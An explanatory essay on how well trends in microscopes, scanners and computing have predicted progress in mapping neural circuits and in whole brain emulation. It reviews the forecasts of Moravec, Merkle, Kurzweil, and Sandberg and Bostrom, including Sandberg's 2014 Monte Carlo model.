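# How well instrument trends have predicted progress in mapping neural circuits

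## What mapping a neural circuit requires

Neural circuit mapping is the study of which nerve cells connect to which, and what those cells do while the animal is alive. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or in a stated part of one, and the synapses that join them. Connectomics is the work of making such maps. The first connectome, of a worm about a millimetre long, was published in 1986. It took fifteen years to make, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The mapping team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the task, so people traced the neurons in coloured pen across printed micrographs.

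The instruments used to map neural circuits have improved greatly. Since the 1990s, forecasters have extrapolated from this improvement to predict when researchers would map a whole human brain and run a working model of it on a computer, which would be a form of artificial intelligence. These predictions depend heavily on which instrument the forecaster tracks, because mapping a brain takes several quite different kinds of work.

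### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells. It has a body, branches called dendrites, which receive most incoming signals, and an axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's own signal out. Axons make mapping hard because following one means tracing a very thin fibre over many thousands of times its width, through tissue full of similar fibres. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre), and the longest in a human run from the surface of the brain to the lower spine.

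Neurons meet at synapses, which are 200 to 800 nm wide. At most synapses, a cleft of 20 to 30 nm separates the two cells. The sending neuron releases a chemical into the cleft, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to signal. The human neocortex alone has an estimated 164 trillion synapses. Some neurons also connect at gap junctions, which pass current directly from cell to cell. Gap junctions are about 2 nm wide, and existing maps often show them incompletely.

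The signal is usually a spike, an all-or-none pulse of voltage that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the axon. At rest, neurons in the human cortex typically average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second, while some sensory neurons in the fruit fly exceed 200 a second when stimulated. In the worm, few neurons seem to spike, and the motor neurons appear to rely on voltages that rise and fall smoothly.

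Other processes are much slower. Neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that adjust how groups of neurons behave, act over seconds to hours. Synapses can change strength within minutes, and axons and dendrites remodel themselves over days or weeks. A connectome therefore shows the wiring as it was when the animal died.

### From dead tissue to a wiring diagram

Structural mapping destroys the brain it maps. Researchers first fix the brain by flushing it with chemicals that hold its structure in place. They then remove it and stain it, usually with osmium or another heavy metal that makes cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope. This produces a hardened block of tissue. The chemicals have to soak in, which limits sample size, and laboratories can now reliably handle samples about a millimetre thick. They must first cut anything bigger into slabs, and smooth slabs get harder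 to cut as the brain gets larger. Fixation is routine in neuroscience, but Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in their influential roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, pointed out that preserving a whole brain is harder than the usual experiment because it involves far more tissue and tolerates far less damage.

The next step is to cut the block. Some methods slice it into sections 30 to 100 nm thick and collect them on a grid, tape or wafer. Others leave the block inside the microscope and repeatedly photograph its face, then remove a layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, which can remove as little as 5 nm at a time. The thickness of the layer limits the finished volume's resolution in depth. Sections tear or go missing, and missing sections are among the main causes of errors that people later have to fix by hand. Ion beams avoid the handling of loose sections, but over long runs the milled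 surface becomes uneven and operators have to flatten it again.

An electron microscope makes a greyscale image of each layer by scanning a beam of electrons across it or shining one through it. The stacked images form a volume of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Connectomics researchers generally ask for voxels of 10 to 20 nm, and at 10 nm the thinnest axon is just five voxels wide. Greyscale images show shapes very well but little of the chemistry, so a map made from them mostly lacks the receptor and transmitter types that determine what a given synapse does.

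Ordinary light microscopes can show the tissue's chemistry, because fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins, but they blur anything finer than about 200 nm. Expansion microscopy avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's molecules apart roughly evenly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a version that expands mouse cortex about sixteenfold, after which a standard light microscope resolves roughly 20 nm sideways and 50 nm in depth. The method's typical failure is a distorted map, caused by the gel swelling unevenly. Nobody has yet tried it at close to the scale of a human brain.

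The images must then be aligned to form a continuous volume. Software shifts and warps each one until its structures meet those in its neighbours. Misalignment is a dominant cause of later mistakes, because a fine axon that jumps sideways between two images looks like one axon ending and another beginning. The best recent software has cut real misalignments to 0.06% of image pairs in some datasets. An axon running one millimetre straight through layers 20 nm thick crosses 50,000 of them, and at that rate about 30 of the image pairs would be misaligned.

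Segmentation is the automatic tracing of each neuron through the volume. A neural network groups the voxels that belong to the same cell, and other networks detect the synapses. The two kinds of error that matter are splits and merges. In a split, the software breaks one neuron into pieces, and every synapse on the detached piece is missing from that neuron's list of connections. In a merge, it fuses two neurons, and each acquires connections that belong to the other.

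Proofreading corrects these errors. Traditionally, a person scrolls through the images and cuts or joins the pieces. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calls this by far the least scalable step and puts the time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. But in the 2025 report, which Schons co-authored, the 40 hours refer to the local axon branches of a pyramidal cell in the cortex, which are about the hardest structures to trace. Simpler cells take less time, and software is taking over a growing share of the work. Another approach tags each neuron with its own combination of proteins, called a barcode, which makes it possible to match two fragments of one cell even where the tracing between them has failed.

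The finished map is a list of neurons and, for each pair, the number of synapses from one to the other. People also say a brain has been "mapped" at several earlier stages, which causes confusion. For one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, the largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed by 2025, software had traced the cells and detected 523 million synapses, but people had fully proofread only about 2% of the neurons. A forecast that a map will exist by some year should specify whether the brain will be imaged, segmented or proofread by then.

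### Recording living tissue

A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each synapse acts, how often each cell fires or how quickly it recovers. To measure these, researchers record the activity of neurons. They use the recordings both to help set the numbers in a computer model of the circuit and to check the finished model.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the familiar hospital brain scan, cannot map a neural circuit because it tracks blood oxygen, and a voxel one millimetre on a side pools tens of thousands of neurons. Resolving single cells generally requires surgery, genetic engineering, or both.

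Electrophysiology measures neurons' electrical activity with electrodes. A modern silicon probe has hundreds of contacts along a thin shank and samples the voltage more than ten thousand times a second, so it can record individual spikes with millisecond timing. It detects only the cells close to the shank, typically hundreds, and at most a few thousand with several probes. Adding shanks causes more damage because each one has to push through the tissue being measured.

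The alternative is to record activity with light. In calcium imaging, researchers film neurons engineered to make a protein that glows when it binds calcium, which rushes into a cell as it fires. This covers far more cells, up to about a million at once in the mouse cortex, but with less precise timing. One common indicator takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its brightness and 150 to fade by half, so a burst of spikes a few milliseconds apart shows up as a single flash. Newer indicators respond faster, but a microscope scanning many depths typically images each cell only one to five times a second. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to the membrane voltage and can show single spikes, but its signals are dim, and the strong light it needs damages cells, which usually limits a session to minutes.

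Light also scatters in brain tissue. The standard deep-imaging technique reaches 600 to 800 micrometres into a mouse's cortex, and the best reaches a little over a millimetre. This limit is the main reason wiring maps and activity recordings have such different prospects. Researchers mapping the wiring of dead tissue can cut away whatever blocks the view, divide the pieces among many microscopes and take years to image them. A living brain has to stay whole and keep working during the recording. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore regard a complete mammalian wiring map as a hard engineering problem, and a complete mammalian activity recording as out of reach for the foreseeable future.

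### Five brains

Most of the research relevant to emulation is on five animals. The neuron counts and volumes below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from the volumes.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume | Voxels at 10 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | 2 × 10¹² |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | 8 × 10¹³ |
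| Adult fruit fly | 130,000–140,000 in the brain; about 166,000 with the nerve cord | 0.04 mm³; 0.054 mm³ with the nerve cord | 4–5 × 10¹³ |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 4–5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1.0–1.4 million mm³ | 1.0–1.4 × 10²¹ |

The nerve cord is the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Estimates of how many neurons a fly has differ mostly because some projects include the nerve cord and others don't. The zebrafish row describes a fish a few days old, which is small and transparent enough to film through. An adult zebrafish has about 10 million neurons.

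Brain volume increases faster than neuron count from fly to mouse to human. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but about 11,000 times the volume, because mammalian neurons are larger and extend further. A human brain has roughly 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 3,000 times the volume. Since microscopes have to image the whole volume, moving from a fly brain to a mouse brain requires much more imaging than one would expect from the neuron counts.

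### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom describe whole brain emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish this from a simulation, which reproduces the outward results, because an emulation also reproduces the internal causal workings at some suitable level of description.

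Sandberg and Bostrom formally define the difference between simulating and emulating a brain. Let the brain's state at time *t* be *x*(*t*). Given input *I*, the next state is *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and the output is *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model with its own rules *F* and *G* simulates the brain if, from a matching starting state and the same series of inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, its states map one to one onto the brain's states and *F* is the same as *f* under that mapping. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model would track the original exactly for long. They ask only that the model stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

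Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because the diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Others use the terms loosely. For example, Schons counts large language models as successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but in a later essay he denies that they are brain simulators at all. Here, "simulation" means any model that matches outputs without reproducing the workings behind them.

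The 2025 report sets the threshold for a "whole" brain at 90% of its neurons. Choosing the level of description is harder. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is possible only if there is some scale below which details can be summarised instead of modelled individually. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants placed that scale between networks of spiking neurons and models that also include the cell's chemistry. They thought a scan with voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nm would be enough. Nobody has settled the question since. Schons's minimum, in the guide, includes a verified wiring diagram, non-neuronal cells, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body, most of which a greyscale image of dead tissue does not show.

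The 2008 roadmap names three capabilities that emulation would need: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan as a software model, and running the model. The 2025 report lists recording the living brain as a separate capability. Both reports assume that emulation could succeed without a full understanding of how a brain produces intelligence, given accurate enough data on the brain's parts and on the local rules by which they affect one another.

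That assumption attracted people forecasting AI because it turned a problem of understanding into one of instruments and computers. The new problem had a well-defined goal that extrapolations of current technology might reach, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom saw no clear measure of how far away AI was. The potential benefit also looked enormous, because anyone with one working emulation could copy it.

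## The argument from instrument trends to brain emulation

Written out in full, the argument that better instruments will lead to AI by way of brain emulation has five premises:

1. Some measure of an instrument, such as the resolution of brain scanners or the computing power that a dollar buys, has improved at a steady rate.
2. It will go on improving at that rate.
3. Once it passes some threshold, researchers will map whole brains.
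4. A map is enough to build a working emulation.
5. Emulation will arrive early enough to be a route to AI, before anyone gets there another way.

"Steady" here means improving by the same percentage each year. If a quantity doubles every *d* years and must improve by a factor of *F*, the wait is *d* × log₂*F* years. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, which means 20 years if the quantity doubles every year and 60 if it doubles every three. Misjudging the target matters much less than misjudging the doubling time, because a target ten times harder adds only 3.3 doublings. Sandberg and Bostrom relied on this in 2008 when they called their own estimates of what an emulation must store and compute "quite debatable" but estimated that a tenfold error would shift the date by only about five years.

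The argument can produce a date even when nobody knows exactly what an emulation requires, but the date depends heavily on which trend the forecaster picks. The best-known forecasters picked different trends, and each changed or rejected at least one of the premises. Most extrapolated the price of computing and assumed that money and engineering could supply the brain instruments.

### The trends that forecasters extrapolated

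Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published an early forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The calculation in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article he adapted from the book, uses estimates of computing power and no data on microscopes or scanners. It starts with the retina, which has about a million outgoing nerve fibres, each carrying some ten results a second. A computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce a comparable result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. Moravec multiplied this by 10,000 to estimate 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. The multiplier was a compromise between the brain-to-retina ratios of neurons (1,000) and volume (100,000). The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that power in a little over twenty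 years and a personal computer in forty.

Moravec's predicted dates changed over the years, as he described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he thought a trillion operations a second would be enough, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide them in about ten years, but nobody funded one. In the 1990s he raised the requirement to 100 trillion, ten times the figure in *Mind Children*. He still expected a personal computer to reach it in about 2030, because computing costs had begun to fall faster.

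The computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated the cost of mapping a whole human brain with electron microscopes in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), which Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first attempt at a careful analysis of brain emulation. He assumed that computing would get at least 100 times cheaper every decade, which would cut the cost of analysing the images from $340 billion to $34 million in twenty years. He assumed no progress in beam current, the flow of electrons that limits how fast the microscopes can take pictures, because he could find reliable predictions about future computers but not about future microscopes.

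Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, did extrapolate trends in the scanners themselves. In an interview excerpted on the economics site Econlib (2005), he said that the resolution of brain scanning in space and time was roughly doubling each year. He told Computerworld, in an interview about his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, that the amount of data about the brain doubled every year. These are different quantities. Doubling a scanner's resolution in all three dimensions gives eight times as many voxels from the same tissue, whereas the amount of data can grow simply because more laboratories are scanning. Kurzweil also grouped together very different instruments. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he wrote about slicing up a frozen brain, imaging a living one with magnetic resonance, and sending microscopic robots through its blood vessels.

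Ray Kurzweil expected the growth to continue because of what he called the Law of Accelerating Returns. He argued that technology, like biological evolution, builds on its past achievements, including better tools for making further progress, so the pace increases. He applied the law to brain scanning because he thought higher-resolution imaging was mainly a matter of computation. That is much truer of some instruments than of others. A faster computer does not help a stain soak into a block of tissue or stop light from scattering in a living brain.

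Kurzweil knew the usual objection that extrapolation ignores whatever might alter the trend. He replied that an evolutionary process draws on two practically unlimited resources, its own increasing order and the chaos of its surroundings. This claim is about technology as a whole, so it could be true even if a particular instrument stopped improving. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end around 2019, when other kinds of computer would take over.

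Kurzweil's second reply was about time frames. In *Planning A Head* (2003), he answered a sceptical magazine editorial by saying that scientists tend to look only one generation of technology ahead. A generation then took five to eight years, he wrote, but the rate of technical change was doubling every decade, so people should expect about a dozen generations in the next thirty years. At a constant pace, there would be only four to six. At least half of the progress he forecast therefore depended on acceleration, which is a stronger assumption than a steady trend.

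Sandberg and Bostrom were more selective. They asked who would pay for each technology that emulation needs, and sorted the technologies accordingly:

| Main source of support | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Mass markets, including the demand behind Moore's law | Processors, memory and data links; virtual bodies and environments |
| Scientific research and niche uses | Microscopy, image processing, computer models of neurons |
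| Emulation itself | Handling large numbers of tissue blocks, scanning large volumes, measuring function from images, identifying cells and synapses automatically |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) treated current trends as a fair guide to future computers, as long as those trends continued. Research-driven technologies were harder to forecast because they get less money, and the amount varies more from year to year. Technologies specific to emulation were the hardest to forecast, because few people worked on them and there was little other demand for them. Connectomics researchers have since taken up several of these for their own work, which has given the technologies more support than they had in 2008.

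The dates in the roadmap's hardware tables are therefore for computers. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that processing power per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the type of machine. On the faster trend, a $1 million computer could run a human brain's worth of simple spiking neurons by 2019, and on the slower trend by 2042. Including the currents and voltages inside each cell moved the dates to 2033 and 2068, and adding the cell's chemistry moved them to 2044 and 2087. A billion-dollar project could have the same power 11 to 19 years sooner. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the electrical detail was enough. On the slower trend, only the billion-dollar project would meet that date, in 2049.

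### From better instruments to a whole map

Merkle's calculation shows that mapping a human brain might depend little on better microscopes. He estimated that each 10 nm voxel would need about 48,000 electrons to give a clear enough image. Imaging a whole human brain at that dose in three years would take 1,000 microscopes, each with a beam current of 0.1 milliamperes, which a commercial model of the time could already reach. At $500,000 each, the microscopes would cost $500 million. He estimated that the whole project would cost under $1 billion within ten to twenty years, and described a complete map of the brain's connections as "only a few decades away".

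In this version of the argument, microscopes are already good enough, but someone has to buy a thousand of them and build equipment to slice a brain into 70,000 sections and move the sections through quickly. Merkle still lacked software to trace the cells, which he considered the most challenging problem before full automation. People could already trace neurons by eye, so he was confident that computers would eventually do it too. He conceded that this reasoning could not show whether "eventually" meant a few years or a few centuries, though he thought current research gave grounds for optimism. He suggested starting at once on something small, such as a fruit fly's nervous system, and thought that fully automatic analysis of a cube of tissue a tenth of a millimetre wide might take a decade.

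Merkle ended by listing his 20 key assumptions. Sandberg and Bostrom praised this as falsifiable design, which means setting out the untested claims behind a proposed technology so that experiments can check them. The list also makes the forecast easier to judge now, because it separates the assumptions about microscopes from those about software.

Kurzweil argued by analogy with the Human Genome Project that better instruments would lead to a complete map of the brain. He wrote in Scientific American that the project would have taken thousands of years with the sequencing machines available two decades earlier. Sequencing capacity then doubled every year, and the project finished on time in 2003. He expected complete maps of the brain's "computationally relevant features" by the 2020s.

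The analogy between genome sequencing and circuit mapping is weaker than it looks. Sequencing machines produced the DNA letters that the genome project was set up to collect, so doubling their output nearly doubled the rate of progress. Microscope images still have to be aligned, traced and proofread to produce a circuit map, and if those steps don't speed up too, a faster microscope mostly adds to the backlog.

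Sandberg and Bostrom put the map and the emulation milestones in order without dating them, and divided the work into two phases. In the first phase, researchers develop methods. They collect test cases where the right answer is known, decide how much detail an emulation needs, and show that they can work out from a scan what neurons and synapses do. This phase should lead to a largely automated pipeline that turns a piece of tissue into a simulation. In the second phase, researchers apply the pipeline to larger and larger nervous systems, starting with a part, such as a retina, then a simple animal such as the worm, an insect or snail that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and finally a human.

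Sandberg and Bostrom's list has no dates, but it could still be wrong if the achievements come in a different order. They allowed for some variation, and thought that the first emulated animal might be more complex than the worm. They also saw no single technology that the others all depended on. Work could proceed in many areas at once, although slow progress in one might reduce demand and funding for related areas. They thought that microscopes needed only modest gains in resolution, and that the most likely obstacles to large-scale emulation were limited computing power and the cost of building scanning facilities.

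### Copying a brain or learning its principles

None of these forecasters thought that a wiring diagram alone would be enough to run an emulation. Merkle wanted to know each synapse's electrical behaviour as well as its location. Electron microscope images reveal some of this behaviour, because synapses that excite the next cell generally look different from those that inhibit it. Chemical stains that bind to particular molecules might reveal the rest, but he left the details for another paper. He estimated the cost of producing a "stick figure" of each neuron, with about 100 bits of information per synapse.

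In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec likewise named a wiring diagram and good models of neurons as the two requirements. Given both, he wrote, an emulation would be a straightforward network simulation, and AI would become a matter of daunting but ordinary work on instruments and computers. He saw a trade-off between computing power and ingenuity. Imitating the brain neuron by neuron uses a lot of computing power but takes little ingenuity, because nobody has to find an efficient substitute for what a group of neurons does. Imitating it at a coarser level needs less power but more ingenuity.

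Sandberg and Bostrom listed the same issue among the main uncertainties of their roadmap. Electron microscope images show so little of a cell's chemistry that researchers might not be able to infer function from them, and would then need a hybrid method or a new kind of scanner. They proposed testing this by imaging a piece of nervous system whose function is already known and checking whether that function can be recovered from the images alone. A faster microscope might make this experiment cheaper, but forecasters can't predict the result from the microscope's speed.

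Kurzweil mostly avoided the problem by aiming to understand the brain. In Scientific American he distinguished this from scanning a brain to "download" it, which would require the location, connections and contents of every neuron and synapse. Understanding would require much less, because each region is highly repetitive, and engineers working on speech recognition had already borrowed from the brain's early processing of sound. He went further in an interview with O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, saying that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm, in a module of about 100 neurons that repeats some 300 million times.

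If he is right about the neocortex, a good scan of a small part might be enough, and the trend would never have to reach a whole brain. But he then gives up the prospect of copying a brain without understanding it, which is what made emulation attractive to forecasters. Someone now has to work out what the module computes, and a scanner's doubling time does not measure progress on that. An Econlib reader objected in 2005 that nobody understood how some important classes of drug worked, let alone the conscious mind. Speaking to Computerworld, Kurzweil dismissed the related worry that a brain might be too complex to understand itself.

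### Whether emulation would come first

In 1989 it was reasonable to think that studying brains might be a faster route to AI. Merkle saw no sign that decades of AI research had brought common sense any closer, and quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's view that success could take 500 years or be just around the corner. Merkle argued that since evolution had already produced intelligence, "direct analysis of natural systems might well be faster" than working out the principles of intelligence from scratch. He was proposing the brain as a source of ideas for AI designers, which did not require a running copy of it.

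Kurzweil's forecast has the same structure but includes dates. He told one interviewer that there would be effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and another that there would be a very accurate simulation of every region by the late 2020s. He called both estimates conservative. He expected the models to then "expand the toolkit" for AI, and people to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. In O'Keefe's interview, he said that 2029 had always been his date for a functioning artificial brain.

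The mid-2020s have passed without the brain models Kurzweil expected. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified biophysics. The models they described as built on real wiring were of the worm and the fruit fly. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI could still prove right, since AI could reach that level with little help from brain scanning.

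Moravec accepted most of the argument from instrument trends but expected AI to come before brain emulation. *After Life* argued that robotics would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, as engineers added abilities to machines in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them. *Dualism Through Reductionism* presented moving human minds into computers as a way for people to keep up with superintelligent machines that would otherwise overtake them in everything. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that imaging was improving rapidly and that it might be possible to simulate whole animal nervous systems within decades, but he did not think this would happen fast enough "to win the race". He argued that building a circuit that does something is usually easier than working out how an existing one does it, that fine-grained simulation takes a lot of computing power, and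 that ethical objections would grow as the simulations approached human scale.

Sandberg and Bostrom left the matter open, and cited the risk that AI would overtake emulation as one reason to estimate dates. The case for watching emulation has since become more modest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still includes emulation as an alternative pathway because its bottlenecks differ from those of deep learning and its milestones are easier to measure.

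### Sandberg's 2014 model

Six years after the roadmap, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put dates on the whole sequence. A Monte Carlo model runs the same calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs worked like this:

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on models that include the detailed electrical behaviour of cells. Use the 2008 tables to convert it into a computing requirement, *C*.
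2. Draw a budget for the computer, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Take a random resample of the historical data on computing power per dollar and fit an S-shaped curve, *M*(*t*), which rises steeply and then levels off. The hardware is ready when *M*(*t*) × *B* reaches *C*.
4. Draw a year within the next thirty in which researchers move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at a whole brain.
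5. Add a random delay for scanning, from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. If the delay comes out negative, drop the minus sign.
6. Add a separate delay to the same starting year for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a running model. This one is much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Emulation arrives when the hardware, the scanning and the neuroscience are all ready, so the latest of the three sets the date.

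In Sandberg's model, only computing has a trend line. Scanning is treated as a project that takes about a decade once someone starts it, a figure Sandberg took from the Human Genome Project. Kurzweil had used the same project to argue for exponential growth. On Sandberg's assumptions, scanning is ready in about 2041 on average, and no measurement of how fast microscopes have improved would change that. Sandberg suggested refining the estimate by looking at other projects that had scaled up a measuring technique.

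He also tried a second set of computing data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and a plain exponential curve that never levels off.

| Computing trend | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Last to arrive | Hardware never sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% | 20% of runs |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% | 51% of runs |
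| Plain exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually hardware | Never happens |

The main version gives emulation a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040, and using the Nordhaus data raises this to 10%. The plain exponential produces much later dates because it follows the long-run average growth of computing and largely misses a speed-up after 2000. Sandberg wrote that the alternatives "do not change the conclusions drastically". This is fair for his broad conclusion, that emulation could go from very unlikely to likely within a few decades, but the predicted date shifts by half a century depending on how one fits a trend to past computing data.

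Sandberg cared which technology came last because it affects how much warning people would get. If computers are the last obstacle, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, so people can see human emulation coming. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could follow a long period of little apparent progress. Computers would have kept improving in the meantime, so a million dollars might buy enough computing to run thousands of emulations on the first day. In some runs of his model, the number was in the billions or far higher, though he was unsure how seriously to take these results.

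Scanning comes last in only 8% of runs, but this is weak evidence that scanning will be easy, because the result follows from the assumption that scanning takes about ten years once someone starts. The neuroscience delay is even less certain. Sandberg doubted that anyone could estimate it, because researchers would have to get well into the problem before they knew which past projects it resembled, and by then the comparison would be too late to help. He described the model as in many ways a combination of his own guesses, and said its main merit was that it showed the effect of each guess.

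The 2064 median also applies only to the runs in which emulation arrives. Since a fifth of the runs in the main version never get enough computing power, the chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40%, assuming researchers can turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg said he could not estimate the probability of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* omits these conditions, giving a probability of about 50% by 2064, and attributes the figure to the 2008 roadmap, which contains no such estimate.

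## How fine a detail brain instruments can resolve

Kurzweil expected the resolution of brain scanners to double every year. In scanners that work on living people, resolution has improved far more slowly and is still an obstacle. It stopped being the main obstacle decades ago for microscopes that work on dead tissue.

An instrument's spatial resolution is the smallest distance between two objects at which it still shows them as separate. This distance often depends on direction. Lateral resolution applies within the plane of an image, and depth resolution applies from one image to the next. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a standard light microscope can separate objects about 250 nm apart laterally and about 550 nm apart in depth. Resolution that is the same in all directions is called isotropic.

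Resolution depends on blur as well as voxel size. Researchers can record voxels as small as they like, but small voxels don't reveal finer detail if the image is blurred. At least two voxels also have to fit across the finest detail. Many published "resolutions" are voxel sizes, so they describe the best case.

### The 2008 threshold

The participants at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop chose voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nm to resolve the thinnest structures that a map has to include. Some axons, and the necks of some dendritic spines (the small stalks on which many synapses sit), are only 40 to 50 nm wide. Tracing such a fibre among many similar ones requires seeing the membrane on both sides. At 5 nm per voxel, a 50 nm axon is ten voxels wide.

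The 50 nm depth is about the thickness of the sections that electron microscopists were already cutting. It makes the required resolution much coarser in depth than laterally. An axon that runs down through the sections shows up as a clear spot in every image, but one that runs sideways may lie within a single section. The 10 nm cubes that many connectomics researchers now prefer have nearly the same volume (1,000 cubic nanometres, against 1,250), so they produce about as much data per brain. They capture somewhat less lateral detail but have much finer depth resolution.

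Sandberg and Bostrom compared the scanning methods available in 2008. These are their figures for the main candidates:

| Method in 2008 | Depth | Lateral | Met 5 × 5 × 50 nm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light microscope combined with a diamond knife | 500 nm | 300 nm | No |
| Electron microscope with a knife inside it | 50–70 nm | 1–20 nm | Not quite |
| Electron microscope with an ion beam | 30–50 nm | 1–20 nm | Yes |
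| Electron microscope, sections collected on tape | 40 nm | 5 nm | Yes |
| Electron microscope, each section tilted and imaged repeatedly | 50 nm | 1 nm | Yes |

They judged that the last three could already show the exact connections between neurons, and even individual vesicles, the tiny packets of transmitter inside a synapse. Electron microscopes had been good enough for much longer. The map of the worm's wiring published in 1986 came from sections about 50 nm thick.

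This makes electron microscope resolution useless for predicting when maps will arrive. In the formula for the waiting time, *d* × log₂*F*, the required improvement *F* is now 1 or less, so the wait is zero whatever the doubling time. Taken literally, the trend implies that researchers could have mapped any brain by 1986, but forty years later nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. Microscopes kept improving over those years, but accurately predicting their resolution would not have helped a forecaster date the next map.

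Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in their roadmap that microscopes appeared to have already reached the necessary resolution if an emulation needs only the wiring and electrical behaviour of cells. They saw the remaining problem as handling the tissue and data of a large brain. Elsewhere they allowed that resolution might need "relatively modest increases". If an emulation also needs the chemistry inside cells, they thought sharper images would be of limited use.

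### Clow's objection

In a 2010 guest post, *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*, Clow dismissed the roadmap's reassurance about resolution as beside the point. "You just can't scan enough of a brain" with microscopes that sharp, he wrote. They mostly show exposed surfaces, so someone would have to slice the brain thinly enough to expose every synapse, which he expected to destroy at least half of the tissue. He thought the method had worked for the worm because a worm is only a couple of neurons thick.

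Clow was right that volume was a much harder problem than resolution, and the roadmap reaches largely the same conclusion. But he was wrong about the cutting, because a knife or ion beam inside the microscope destroys each layer only after it has been imaged. The tape-collecting machine, a Harvard prototype, had already cut a 0.1 mm³ sample into 400 sections, each 45 nm thick. Researchers have since reconstructed whole adult fly brains, which are far more than two neurons thick. His objection is still reasonable for mammals, where it is unclear whether anyone can repeat the cutting and imaging enough times.

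He also suspected that an emulation would need to include the shapes that individual proteins fold into. If he was right, the 2008 threshold was the wrong target, and passing it meant less progress toward emulation than the roadmap suggests.

### Where finer resolution has helped

Better depth resolution makes axons easier to trace. Suppose the sections lie flat and an axon 40 nm wide slants through them at 60 degrees from the vertical. Each section shows the axon as an oval 80 nm long. If the sections are 50 nm thick, the oval moves 87 nm sideways from one image to the next, so the two ovals don't overlap. A person or a program has to work out which of several nearby ovals is the same axon. If an ion beam removes only 5 nm at a time, the oval moves 9 nm and mostly overlaps the previous one.

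In 2008, ion beams removed 30 to 50 nm at a time, and they now remove much thinner layers. The main benefit is that people have fewer tracing errors to correct, so a map could be finished sooner. How much sooner depends on how long corrections take, which the resolution figure does not measure.

Light microscopes, unlike electron microscopes, did fall short of the threshold in 2008. One method used patterned illumination to get around the limit set by the wavelength of light and reached 50 nm, but it needed light so intense that it damaged the sample. Expansion microscopy has since done better, although early versions reached only about 70 nm. Its effective resolution is the microscope's resolution divided by the expansion factor, so a sixteenfold expansion should improve 250 nm to about 16 nm sideways and 550 nm to about 34 nm in depth. In practice, researchers get 20 nm and 50 nm.

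Expansion microscopy is the best example of resolution changing what researchers can do, because it lets them trace neurons with a microscope that can also show molecular labels. The improvement would have been hard to predict from a trend in microscopes, since it came from swelling the tissue in a gel and the lenses stayed much the same.

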